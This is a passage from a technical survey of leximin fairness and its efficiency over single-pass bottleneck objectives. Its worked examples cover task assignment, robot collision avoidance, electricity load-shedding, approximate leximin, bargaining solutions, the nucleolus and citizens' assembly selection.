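This settles worker 3's job but leaves two options for workers 1 and 2. They can do jobs 1 and 2 at costs of 3 and 5 respectively, or swap jobs at costs of 2 and 4. The bottleneck is 7 either way, although swapping lowers both workers' costs.

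The waste can be much larger. Suppose only worker A can do job 1, which takes 10 minutes. Workers B and C can divide jobs 2 and 3 in two ways. One takes B 2 minutes and C 3, and the other takes each of them 9. The outcome vectors are (10, 2, 3) and (10, 9, 9). Both have a bottleneck of 10, but (10, 2, 3) dominates (10, 9, 9), in which B works 7 minutes longer and C 6 minutes longer without saving A any time. The threshold algorithm stops at 10, so it never deletes the 9-minute assignments.

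### Continuing past the costliest pairing

The *lexicographic bottleneck assignment problem* applies the cost version of leximin to assignments, so it selects (10, 2, 3). A leximin optimum always exists here because there are finitely many assignments, but a max-min fair vector may not exist.

One exact method replaces each cost with a steeply increasing weight and minimises the total weight. In the example, the costs 2, 3, 9 and 10 become 1, 4, 16 and 64. Three pairings at one level weigh less than one at the next, so reductions at lower cost levels can never offset an extra pairing at a higher level. The assignment (10, 2, 3) has a total weight of 69, compared with 96 for (10, 9, 9). The method works because there are only finitely many cost levels, but the weights can become very large. With 100 workers and 10,000 different costs, the largest weight has about 20,000 digits.

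The standard exact method avoids such weights. For n workers and n jobs, it runs n rounds, each solving one bottleneck problem and one problem of minimising a total cost, and its running time grows as n⁴. *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* presents a greedy alternative whose running time grows as n³. The greedy method finds a bottleneck pairing, makes that assignment final, removes the worker and job from the problem, and repeats.

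Ties can lead the greedy method to a dominated assignment. Suppose worker 1 needs 2 minutes for either job, while worker 2 needs 1 minute for job 1 and 2 minutes for job 2. The best assignment gives job 1 to worker 2, with times (2, 1). But the bottleneck is 2 in both possible assignments, so the method may begin by fixing worker 1 to job 1. Worker 2 must then take job 2, which gives times (2, 2), and (2, 1) dominates these.

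This danger is absent when the pairing being fixed has a positive *price of absence*. That price is the amount by which the bottleneck would rise if the pairing were unavailable, or infinity if no complete assignment exists without it. A pairing with a positive price belongs to every bottleneck-optimal assignment, so fixing it excludes none of them. If every pairing has a positive price when the method fixes it, the result is the only solution to the lexicographic problem. In the two-worker example, every candidate for the first step has a price of zero.

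The greedy method is guaranteed to be correct if all the costs differ, because only one pairing can then have the bottleneck cost, and removing it must make the bottleneck worse. Exact distances almost never tie, but times rounded to the minute often do. The algorithm reports whether all the prices were positive, so a planner can use the slower exact method when they were not. Positive prices guarantee a correct result, but the greedy method can also break a tie correctly by luck without them.

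### Keeping robots apart

Wood, Khoo and colleagues (2020) use these prices to prevent collisions between robots in *Collision Avoidance Based on Robust Lexicographic Task Assignment*. They assign robots to destinations with the greedy method, using distances as costs, and record each pairing's price when the method fixes that pairing. They call this price the *robustness margin*.

Suppose the method assigns robot P a trip of length w with margin μ, and assigns robot Q later. If P and Q exchanged destinations, at least one of them would face a trip of at least w + μ. Otherwise both new trips would be shorter than w + μ, so the exchange would be an alternative to P's pairing that made the margin smaller than μ.

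Suppose the robots came within a safety distance s of each other. The distance from P's start to Q's destination would then be at most P's distance from its start, plus s, plus Q's remaining distance. The same holds with the robots reversed. If both totals were below w + μ, the robots could exchange destinations with both distances below w + μ, which is a contradiction. To keep them farther apart than s, it is therefore enough to limit each robot's distance from its start and from its destination so that these totals stay below w + μ. The limit around the start grows over time while the limit around the destination shrinks. Every robot has room to move as long as all the margins exceed s.

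In a simulation with eight robots and six destinations, the assigned trips ranged from 59 to 88 metres. The smallest margin was 9.02 metres and the safety distance was 3 metres, so the condition held. The robots started facing the wrong way and had steering disturbances, but they stayed within their permitted areas. The guarantee covers every collision involving a robot with a destination, but not a collision between the two idle robots. To stay within its limits, a robot needs a shared timetable and the assignment results, but not the other robots' current positions.

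A single pass would give only the margin for the longest trip. The later passes are useful here for reasons unrelated to fairness, since the robots don't benefit from shorter trips.

### When only the finishing time matters

The objection to (10, 9, 9) assumes that B's and C's times matter in themselves. If a team cannot proceed until all three jobs are done, and nobody minds how long each job takes, then only the finishing time matters, and the bottleneck objective measures exactly that. Both assignments finish at 10, so neither dominates the other. Michael and colleagues give the example of assigning decoys to incoming threats so that the last threat is diverted as early as possible.

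This is a sound defence of the single-pass objective, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. It fails if workers benefit from finishing sooner, for example because they can then go home. It also fails if machines use power while they run, or if a worker who finishes early could start something else. The defence also poorly fits the transport of perishable goods, another application that Michael and colleagues mention. Each load spoils according to the length of its own journey, so a needlessly slow lorry wastes food even if another lorry arrives later.

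Uncertainty weakens the defence further, because it gives even a planner who cares only about the finishing time a reason to avoid the dominated assignment. If B takes 2 minutes longer than expected, (10, 9, 9) becomes (10, 11, 9) and the team finishes late. Under (10, 2, 3), B could overrun by 8 minutes without delaying the team.

Michael and colleagues calculate how much all the costs can change at once before a different pairing becomes the bottleneck. In their example, the bottleneck pairing has a cost of 7. If it were unavailable, the bottleneck would be 8, and the best bottleneck for the other two workers is 4. The gaps are therefore 1 and 3, and each cost can change by up to half the smaller gap, or 0.5. In the example with A, B and C, nobody can replace A, so only the gap between 10 and 3 counts, and all the times can change by up to 3.5 minutes.

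They conclude that changes within these limits do not require reassignment. But this holds only if the original assignment also minimised, in a second pass, the longest time among the remaining workers. B's 2-minute overrun is within the limit of 3.5, and A's job remains the bottleneck of the best assignment, but a team that had chosen (10, 9, 9) would finish in 11 minutes and would have to swap B's and C's jobs to get back to 10.

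### Dividing scarce electricity

When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the operator has to disconnect some households. Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025), in *Fairly Wired*, ask how to do this fairly. In their model, each household needs a fixed amount of power and gets no benefit from less. For example, a washing machine that needs 1 kilowatt does not run on half a kilowatt. A household's outcome is the share of the period during which it has power. At any moment, the households with power must not together need more than the supply, and each must have a route to the power station that passes only through other households with power.

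In one of their examples, three households need 2 units each and the supply is 4. Household 2's only route to the station passes through household 1, while household 3 has its own line. Households 2 and 3 can never have power at the same time, because household 1 would need it too and the total would be 6. At least one of them therefore has power at most half the time.

One bottleneck-optimal plan supplies households 1 and 2 for half the period and household 3 alone for the other half, which gives (½, ½, ½). But 2 units are idle in the second half, and using them to supply household 1 gives (1, ½, ½), which dominates the first plan and is the leximin optimum.

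Finding even a bottleneck optimum is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Fairly Wired* proves this for a supply equal to half the total demand, with no restrictions from the network. If every household has power at least half the time, the whole supply must be in use at every moment, so the households with power always account for exactly half the total demand. Deciding whether everyone can have power half the time therefore means deciding whether the households' demands can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

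*Fairly Wired* contains no experiments, but *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026), which studies the single-pass objective, does. Its method places households in q groups so that each group's total demand fits within the supply and each household belongs to exactly k groups. If every group has power for 1/q of the time, every household has it for k/q. Suppose three households need 2, 1 and 1 units and the supply is 3. Dividing them into two separate groups gives each household power for half the time, while rotating through all three possible pairs gives each household two-thirds.

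They tested fast approximate versions of this method in simulations based on the demands of 367 Nigerian households over 2,184 hours. They set each day's supply at the average hourly demand for that day. With k = 100, the better version gave every household about 1,951 hours of power, or 89% of the time. Under the earlier methods they compared, the worst-off household got at most 1,922 hours. One earlier method delivered 0.1% more hours in total, but its best-off household got 123 hours more than its worst-off.

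These results do not show how much leximin would have added. Requiring each household to belong to exactly k groups gives every household power for the same amount of time, even when that is wasteful. Suppose three households need 1, 3 and 3 kilowatts and the supply is 4. The two larger households can never have power together, so equal treatment gives each household power half the time, although the smallest could have it all the time.

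The same waste appears when the outcome is the energy received rather than the time. In another example from Baghel and colleagues, the households need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and the supply is 5. One plan divides an hour into six equal parts. Household 1 has power in all six, household 2 in three of them and household 3 in two others. Each household receives 1 kilowatt-hour, but in the remaining part only household 1 has power and 4 kilowatts go unused. Dropping that part and dividing the hour equally among the other five raises households 2 and 3 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours each, while household 1 still receives 1, the most it can use.

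Their remedy is to give the households with the smallest demands power all the time, share the remaining supply among the others, and compare the results for different cut-offs by leximin. This removes waste and can also make the division more equal. Suppose the demands are 5, 4 and 1 kilowatts and the supply is 6. The smallest household can never receive more than 1 kilowatt-hour, so a single pass may also give only 1 kilowatt-hour to the household that needs 5 kilowatts, while the one that needs 4 kilowatts gets 3.2 kilowatt-hours. No plan dominates this one, but leximin gives each of the two larger households about 2.2 kilowatt-hours.

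Baghel and colleagues tried four approximate methods for sharing energy on the Nigerian data. One gave households without permanent power an amount of time with power roughly inversely proportional to their demand, and another gave them equal time. They scored each method by adding up the smallest amount of energy that any of these households received in each hour of shortage. The inverse-time method scored 28% higher than the equal-time method but delivered about 3% less energy in total. The household that receives the least can change from hour to hour, so the score does not measure what any one household received over the 13 weeks.

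### How an error in the first pass spreads

For problems this hard, a solver may find only an approximate answer to each pass, and later passes then build on that error. Suppose two people share 1 unit, so the correct answer is 0.5 each, but the solver reports 0.49. Either person could then have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so a test for saturation would find neither person saturated, and a procedure that relies on that test might never finish. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Leximin Approximation* to show why existing methods need changing.

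It is not obvious how to define an approximate leximin solution. Suppose the leximin optimum is (1, 2, 3) and errors of 10% are acceptable. One definition accepts any outcome in which every entry is at least 90% of the optimum, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But if the smallest entry may fall to 0.9, then (0.9, 1000, 1000) may also be feasible, and it is far better than (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). Another definition requires each later entry to be at least 90% of the best value possible given the errors already allowed in the smaller entries. This is too strict, because the second-smallest entry would then have to be at least 900, which would rule out the exact optimum (1, 2, 3).

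Hartman and colleagues avoid both problems. They use an accuracy factor α between 0 and 1 and compare outcomes with their entries sorted from smallest to largest. They reject an outcome only if, for some position k, another feasible outcome has a k-th entry more than 1/α times as large and every earlier entry at least as large. With α = 0.9, this rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), because (0.9, 1000, 1000) has the same smallest entry and a far larger second entry. It accepts both (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000).

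Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, argue that approximate leximin can be preferable to exact leximin. The exact version ranks giving every group 0.01 above giving one group 0 and all the others 1. They propose a version that ignores tiny differences like the one between 0 and 0.01, which may be just noise in the estimates.

The *ordered-outcomes method*, by Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński, works without identifying which entries are saturated. The first pass maximises the smallest outcome and records it as a target. The second maximises the sum of the two smallest outcomes while keeping the smallest at or above its target, and records the increase over the first target. Each later pass adds the next-smallest outcome to the sum and keeps all the earlier totals at or above their targets. With n outcomes, the method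 always takes n passes.

It uses sums because they are easier to optimise. The sum of the ℓ smallest outcomes is at least c exactly when every group of ℓ outcomes adds up to at least c, and each of those conditions is linear in the outcomes. To avoid listing every group, the method uses the fact that the sum of the ℓ smallest outcomes is the largest possible value of

ℓy − [max(0, y − x₁) + … + max(0, y − xₙ)]

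over all numbers y. For (1, 2, 9) and ℓ = 2, choosing y = 2 gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is 1 + 2.

With sums, however, an error in one pass changes what the next pass maximises. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which two people's outcomes add up to at most 200 and the first person's cannot exceed 100. The exact answer is (100, 100). Suppose the solver guarantees only 90% of the best value in each pass. The first pass may record 90 instead of 100. The second pass can then add at most 200 − 90 = 110, and the solver may stop at 99, for example with (94.5, 94.5). But (94.5, 105.5) was feasible, and 105.5 is more than 94.5/0.9 = 105, so the result narrowly fails to be a 0.9-approximation even though the solver reached 90% in both passes.

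Hartman and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit that does not depend on the number of outcomes. Let vₖ be the k-th smallest outcome in the final answer and zₖ the target from pass k. Let Dₖ be the amount by which the sum of the k smallest outcomes exceeds the sum of the first k targets. The final answer was already feasible in pass k, where it would have scored vₖ + Dₖ₋₁. The solver achieved at least α times the best score, so zₖ ≥ α(vₖ + Dₖ₋₁), and therefore

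Dₖ ≤ (1 − α)(vₖ + Dₖ₋₁).

Each pass carries forward only a fraction 1 − α of the earlier excess. No outcome before the k-th exceeds vₖ, so summing the shrinking contributions gives Dₖ₋₁ ≤ vₖ(1 − α)/α.

Now take a rival whose k − 1 smallest outcomes are at least as large as those in the final answer, and let yₖ be its k-th smallest. It would have scored at least yₖ + Dₖ₋₁ in pass k, and no feasible outcome could score more than zₖ/α. The final answer meets all the targets, so zₖ ≤ vₖ + Dₖ₋₁. Together, these give

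yₖ ≤ (vₖ + Dₖ₋₁)/α − Dₖ₋₁ ≤ vₖ(1 − α + α²)/α².

So a solver with accuracy α produces a leximin approximation with factor α²/(1 − α + α²). For α = 0.9 this is 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89, and the example above achieves 94.5/105.5, or about 0.896. The extra loss is negligible for an accurate solver, where 0.99 becomes 0.9899, but large for a poor one, where 0.5 becomes one-third. If a randomised solver reaches its stated accuracy with probability p in each pass, it does so in all n passes with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 50 passes, that is only about 61%, although repeating each pass and keeping the best result raises the probability.

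*Fairly Wired* relies on a later result with a different guarantee, from *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*. That paper shows how to turn a solver for weighted totals into a leximin solver for lotteries, with no loss in the accuracy factor. If people's benefits from several items add up, finding one fixed allocation that maximises the smallest benefit is NP-hard, but finding a leximin-optimal lottery over allocations takes only polynomial time, because giving each item to whoever has the highest weighted value for it maximises the weighted total.

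For electricity, shares of time replace probabilities, so households receive their shares in practice rather than only in expectation. The weighted problem is to choose the most valuable set of households that fits the supply. If the network is a tree, with only one route between any two points, *Fairly Wired* solves this problem to any desired accuracy by rounding the weights and working inwards from the households furthest from the station. The resulting plan is a leximin approximation with factor 1 − ε for any ε above zero, and the running time is polynomial in the number of households and in 1/ε.

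This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it uses a looser definition of approximation. Running a plan for a fraction α of the time, and cutting everyone off for the rest, multiplies each outcome by α. The definition requires only that leximin rank the approximate plan at least as high as every rival plan reduced in this way. In the example with three households, the wasteful plan gives (½, ½, ½), while the optimum (1, ½, ½) run for 99% of the time gives (0.99, 0.495, 0.495). Leximin ranks the wasteful plan higher because its smallest outcome is 0.5 rather than 0.495. The same happens for every α below 1, so a dominated plan can satisfy the guarantee however small ε is.

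The 2023 definition would reject (½, ½, ½) for any α above 0.5, because (1, ½, ½) has the same two smallest outcomes and a largest outcome twice as big. The algorithm in *Fairly Wired* may well avoid such plans in practice, since it goes on to optimise the later outcomes, but its guarantee does not rule them out. An operator can remove some of the waste by checking each group of households for spare supply and adding any household that fits and has a route to the station. In the example, this gives household 1 power for the whole period and takes nothing from the other two.

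## Bargaining and the division of joint gains

The operators and planners in the previous sections could impose an allocation. In a *bargaining problem*, the people affected must all agree on one. John Nash set out the standard model in 1950. It uses a number, called utility, to represent how much a player values an outcome. The model has a *feasible set*, which contains the utilities each possible agreement would give the players, and a *disagreement point*, which is the utilities they get if talks fail.

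In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the EU during accession. If they fail to agree, the existing tariff remains and the country does not join. The players can agree to settle a question by lottery, which makes the feasible set convex. The theory usually also assumes free disposal down to the disagreement point.

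A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one feasible vector for each such problem. Some theorists use these rules to predict what negotiators will agree to, and others use them to advise an arbitrator.

### Equal gains and equal shares

Kalai (1977) introduced the *egalitarian solution* in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It raises every player's utility from the disagreement point by the same amount, up to the boundary of the feasible set.

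The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which Howard Raiffa had proposed in 1953 and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived from axioms, equalises shares instead. A player's *ideal* utility is the most that player could get under any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The solution raises all players from the disagreement point towards their ideals, so that each has always covered the same fraction of the distance, and stops at the boundary. If d is the disagreement point and a is the vector of ideals, the two solutions are

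d + t(1, …, 1) and d + t(a − d),

each with the largest t that keeps the vector feasible.

In one version of Kıbrıs's example, a tariff rate t between 0 and 1 gives the EU a utility of 2(1 − t) and the candidate a utility of t, and both get 0 if talks fail. The egalitarian solution sets 2(1 − t) equal to t, so the tariff is ⅔ and both get ⅔. The ideal utilities are 2 for the EU and 1 for the candidate. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player half of its ideal, so the tariff is ½, the EU gets 1 and the candidate gets ½.

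Writing the EU's utility as 1 − t would describe the same preferences in different units. The egalitarian tariff would then fall to ½, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff would not change. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if the players' units of utility are comparable.

### Three players and a lost half unit

Suppose players 1 and 2 have one unit to split, and player 3 can independently have up to one unit. The feasible set is

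x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₃ ≤ 1, with no entry below 0,

and the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). Each player's ideal is 1, so both solutions raise all three utilities equally. At ½ each, players 1 and 2 have used up their unit, and both solutions stop at (½, ½, ½). But (½, ½, 1) is feasible and dominates it. Player 3 loses half a unit that neither of the others could have used.

The bottleneck optima here are the vectors (½, ½, z) with z between ½ and 1. A solver that maximises the smallest gain might happen to return (½, ½, 1). The two bargaining solutions require equal gains or equal shares, so they always select (½, ½, ½), which every other bottleneck optimum dominates.

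The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail Pareto-optimality when there are three players. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, describe a case where any one player can have a utility of 1 if the other two get 0. The players can also choose 0.6 each, 0.6 for players 1 and 2 with 0.7 for player 3, or a lottery over any of these options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 0.6, although player 3 could have 0.7 without the others getting less.

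A more recent rule has the same flaw. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives a solution that first gives each of n players 1/n of their ideal and then divides the remainder equally. In the problem with the separate unit, each player gets ⅓ and then another ⅙, so the result is again (½, ½, ½).

Nash's solution avoids the waste in a single step by maximising the product of the players' gains, which rises whenever one player gains and nobody loses, as long as all the gains are positive. In the three-player problem it selects (½, ½, 1). However, it does not always maximise the smallest gain. When the EU's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is the square root of t, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give both players about 0.62, while Nash's gives the EU 0.67 and the candidate 0.58.

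### Why two players usually hide the problem

With two players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose utilities are scaled so that both players have a disagreement utility of 0 and an ideal of 1. The solution then gives both players the same utility, k, which is the largest equal utility available. If k is 1, neither player can gain more. If k is less than 1, suppose some agreement gives player 1 k and player 2 more than k. A lottery between that agreement and a small chance of one that gives player 1 the ideal of 1 would raise player 1 above k and still leave player 2 above k. Both players could then have more than k, which contradicts k being the largest equal utility available.

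With two players, the egalitarian solution can fail to be Pareto-optimal, but only when one player already receives the most they could gain. If player 1 can gain at most 1 and player 2 can independently gain up to 3, the egalitarian solution is (1, 1), which (1, 3) dominates. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (1, 3).

The lottery argument works because the only player with a surplus can give some of it up to help the only player who is stuck. With three players, two can be stuck because each can gain only at the other's expense. Starting from (½, ½, 1), a lottery that includes (1, 0, 1) helps player 1 but hurts player 2, and player 3 cannot compensate player 2 by giving up surplus.

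### What an efficient rule has to give up

One might expect a small correction to make the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution efficient for larger groups while keeping its other properties. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that this is impossible. The property at stake is *restricted monotonicity*, which requires that nobody gets less when the feasible set expands but everyone's ideal stays the same. For three or more players, no rule is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and monotonic in this sense. (A symmetric rule gives everyone the same utility whenever the problem looks the same from every player's position.)

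The three-player problem proves it. Every Pareto-optimal outcome there gives player 3 exactly 1. If we enlarge the feasible set to include every vector whose entries are at most 1 and sum to at most 2, player 3 can in effect pass utility to the others. Each player's ideal is still 1, and the new problem is symmetric, so an efficient, symmetric rule must select (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Player 3 falls from 1 to ⅔ even though the change only added options.

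Roth's own version of the smaller problem has no free disposal, so it contains only (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and mixtures of these. The only mixture that gives all three players the same utility is (0, 0, 0), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves everyone with nothing. The bottleneck objective selects (½, ½, 1), which is efficient. The loss comes entirely from requiring equal shares, which can waste far more than maximising the minimum does.

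The egalitarian solution satisfies an even stricter condition, *strong monotonicity*, under which no player gets less when the feasible set expands, even if the ideals change. Any symmetric and weakly Pareto-optimal rule with this property must leave player 3's half unit unused. Kıbrıs proves the corresponding result for two players, and the argument carries over.

Suppose such a rule gave 0.7 to player 3 in the original problem, and we then add the option (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and all lotteries between it and the old options. The enlarged problem contains a simpler one in which each player can independently have up to 0.6, where the rule must select (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). By strong monotonicity, everyone must also get at least 0.6 in the enlarged problem. Only the new option achieves this, because every other option gives players 1 and 2 less than 1.2 between them. Player 3 then falls from 0.7 to 0.6,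 which violates strong monotonicity. The same argument rules out any amount above ½.

This guarantee is the best defence of stopping after one pass, since a group whose members never lose from new opportunities has less reason to obstruct them. In the example, however, player 3 gains from the expansion only because the egalitarian solution had previously withheld half a unit. When the feasible set expands to allow (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), player 3 rises from ½ to ⅔. Under an efficient rule, player 3 would have fallen from 1 to the same ⅔, so the egalitarian solution spares player 3 a fall but leaves player 3 worse off before the expansion and no better off after it.

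### Imai's lexicographic solution

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, modifies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by continuing to raise any utilities that can still increase after the first stop. The method scales each player's utility so that the disagreement value is 0 and the ideal value is 1, then applies water-filling to the scaled utilities. In the three-player problem, the first pass ends at (½, ½, ½) and the second raises player 3's utility to 1. The result is the leximin optimum of the scaled problem, which is unique because the feasible set is convex.

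Imai proved that exactly one solution satisfies five axioms. As Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, states them, they are:

- *Pareto-optimality.*
- *Anonymity.* If the players exchange positions in the problem, their utilities change places accordingly.
- *Scale invariance.* Measuring a player's utility in different units does not change the agreement.
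- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives other than the ideal point.* Removing options does not change the outcome, as long as the selected vector remains feasible and every player's ideal stays the same.
- *Individual monotonicity.* If the feasible set expands, but the combinations of utilities available to all the players except one stay the same, that one player does not get less.

The fourth axiom weakens one of Nash's by adding the condition about ideals. Suppose two players split one unit equally, and then a new limit prevents player 2 from getting more than ½. Nash's axiom requires the split to stay at (½, ½) because it is still feasible. Critics argue that player 2 now has less to aspire to and will probably settle for less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Imai solutions both move to (⅔, ⅓), which gives each player two-thirds of their ideal.

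Imai's solution avoids Roth's result because of its fifth axiom. In the original three-player problem, players 1 and 2 can have at most 1 between them. After the expansion they can have 1 each if player 3 gets nothing. Because the combinations available to players 1 and 2 have changed, the fifth axiom allows player 3's payoff to fall. Restricted monotonicity rules this out, since it depends only on the ideals, which stay the same.

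The rule that continues satisfies all five axioms, while the original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which stops after the first pass, satisfies all but Pareto-optimality. Continuing also restores Pareto-optimality when the players are not treated equally. Driesen describes weighted versions in which some players' utilities rise faster than others'. If player 1's utility rises twice as fast as those of the other two players, the first pass ends at (⅔, ⅓, ⅓) and the second at (⅔, ⅓, 1).

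### Can efficiency be derived instead of assumed?

Imai's theorem takes Pareto-optimality as an axiom, so it may not persuade someone who does not already accept Pareto-optimality. Real negotiators often reach inefficient agreements because of delay or because they do not know each other's utilities. For this reason, Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, examines the effect of dropping Pareto-optimality from a different set of axioms, due to William Thomson and Terje Lensberg. Their axioms characterise leximin on utilities that are comparable between players, without rescaling them to the ideals.

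The remaining axioms are anonymity, a form of individual monotonicity and *consistency*. Consistency means that if some players leave with their agreed utilities and the others renegotiate what is left, they reach the same result as before. Driesen proves that the only rules satisfying these three axioms are the leximin rules with a ceiling α, which give each player the smaller of α and their leximin utility. With α = ¾, the solution to the three-player problem is (½, ½, ¾).

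Adding two modest conditions removes the ceiling. The first is that multiplying all the utilities in a problem by the same factor multiplies the result by that factor, and the second is that everyone gets more than their disagreement utility. Only leximin satisfies these conditions together with the other three, so efficiency follows without being assumed. Driesen warns that the scaling condition may not hold in practice, since people may bargain differently when more is at stake.

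The egalitarian solution meets every condition on this list except consistency. Suppose three players agree to (½, ½, ½), and players 1 and 2 leave with ½ each. Player 3 then faces a one-player problem with up to one unit available, and the egalitarian solution to that problem is 1, not ½. This objection is harder to dismiss than an appeal to efficiency alone, because it comes from applying the egalitarian solution to its own result.

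An arbitrator who wants the leximin outcome may not know the players' utilities. Goel and Krishnaswamy construct a game in which players who know each other's utilities make proposals and choose between pairs of outcomes. If everyone acts in their own interest at every stage, the game can end only at the lexicographic solution. The result requires that every outcome that is best for one player leave all the others at their disagreement utilities. Their example meets this condition, but the problem with the separate unit does not, since (½, ½, 1) is among player 3's best outcomes.

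### Cooperative games and the nucleolus

In a bargaining problem, only the whole group can produce gains. A *cooperative game* also specifies what each smaller group, or *coalition*, could earn by itself. Here the earnings are money that the members can divide freely, and the question is how to divide what the whole group earns.

Given a proposed division, a coalition's *excess* is what it could earn alone minus what its members would receive in total. A positive excess means the members would do better by leaving. The *least core* contains the divisions that make the largest excess as small as possible, ignoring the empty coalition and the full group. This applies a bottleneck criterion to coalitions instead of people. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, minimises the largest excess, then the second-largest, and so on.

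Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, the full group of three can also earn 1, and every other coalition earns 0. If player 3 receives c, the excess of {1, 2} is c and the excess of {3} is −c. The larger of these two excesses is smallest when c = 0, so the least core contains every division (t, 1 − t, 0) with t between 0 and 1. The largest excess is 0 in all of them.

| Division | {1, 2} | {3} | {1} | {1, 3} | {2} | {2, 3} |
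|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

The later passes minimise the larger of −t and −(1 − t), which gives t = ½. The nucleolus is (½, ½, 0).

Every division in the least core distributes the same total of 1, so none dominates another in what the players receive. Nor does any dominate another in the coalitions' excesses. Each player belongs to three of the six coalitions in the table, so the six excesses always add up to 1 − 3 = −2, and reducing one means increasing another. The later passes therefore select a unique division but do not improve efficiency.

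Symmetry between players 1 and 2 would have been enough to select (½, ½, 0), but the nucleolus also selects a division when the players are not symmetric. Suppose player 1 can earn 0.4 alone, and also 0.4 with player 3, while everything else stays the same. The least core now contains the divisions (t, 1 − t, 0) with t between 0.4 and 1. The excesses that vary with t are 0.4 − t for {1} and {1, 3}, and t − 1 for {2} and {2, 3}. They are equal at t = 0.7, so the nucleolus is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Player 1 gets the 0.4 it could earn without player 2, plus half of the remaining 0.6.

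The case for continuing is weaker here than in bargaining. In bargaining, moving from (½, ½, ½) to (½, ½, 1) makes no one worse off, so players 1 and 2 have no reason to object. In the first cooperative game, moving from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (½, ½, 0) reduces player 1's payoff by 0.4. No coalition could earn more by leaving under either division, so player 1 can reasonably question whether reducing the third-largest excess justifies the loss.

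## Choosing members of citizens' assemblies by lottery

A *citizens' assembly* is a panel of members of the public who meet to study and discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers choose the panel by *sortition*, or random selection. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who agree to take part form the *pool*. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that average response rates are typically between 2% and 5%, and that some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more readily than others.

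Organisers set quotas to keep the panel representative. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin. Its quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

Many panels can usually meet the quotas, and the organiser has to choose a lottery over them. Each volunteer's outcome is their probability of being selected. With k seats and n volunteers, equal treatment would give everyone a probability of k/n. The quotas usually make this impossible, because volunteers from under-represented groups must have a better chance than the rest.

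### Equal chances and a fixed total

Suppose a panel has two seats, one for a group of four volunteers and one for a group of two. The four share one seat, so their selection probabilities add up to 1, and the lowest probability in the whole pool is at most ¼ however the second seat is divided. Any division of the second seat that gives both people at least ¼ is therefore optimal under maximin, including (½, ½) and (¾, ¼). Only (½, ½) is optimal under leximin, because it raises the fifth-lowest probability from ¼ to ½.

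Choosing (¾, ¼) is Pareto-efficient. Every panel has exactly k members, so the volunteers' selection probabilities always add up to k, which is 2 here. Because the total is fixed, no lottery can dominate another, and Flanigan and colleagues note that every selection method is trivially Pareto-efficient. Adding a small multiple of the sum to the bottleneck objective, or choosing the bottleneck optimum with the largest sum, would therefore leave (½, ½) and (¾, ¼) tied.

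The case for leximin must therefore rest on equality. If the two people in the second group have the same features, nothing about them justifies giving one three times the other's chance. Leximin always gives such people equal probabilities. If their probabilities differed, the organiser could swap them on every panel without breaking a quota, then toss a coin to choose between the original lottery and the swapped one. Both would get the average of their old probabilities and nobody else's would change, so leximin would rank the new lottery higher.

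An organiser could apply this coin toss to a maximin lottery without using leximin, but the toss does not help people with different features. Flanigan and colleagues give an example with five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel must have two young members and one old one, and must include both sexes. Only one of Bob and Ella can be chosen, so the lowest probability is at most ½. One maximin lottery gives Alice and Ciara ¾ each and the other three ½ each. Leximin gives all three young people ⅔, which raises Dan's probability by ⅙ and lowers Alice's and Ciara's by 1/12 each.

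Optimising other measures of equality, such as the Gini coefficient, would also give each young person a probability of ⅔ here. Leximin becomes more controversial when raising the lowest probabilities makes one person's probability very high.

### Computing the lottery

An algorithm cannot list every valid panel in a realistic pool, and even finding one is NP-hard, although modern solvers usually manage it quickly. Fortunately, some optimal lottery always uses at most n + 1 different panels. MAXIMIN, the algorithm for the bottleneck objective, builds a short list of panels by *column generation*:

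1. Find the lottery over the listed panels that makes the lowest probability as high as possible.
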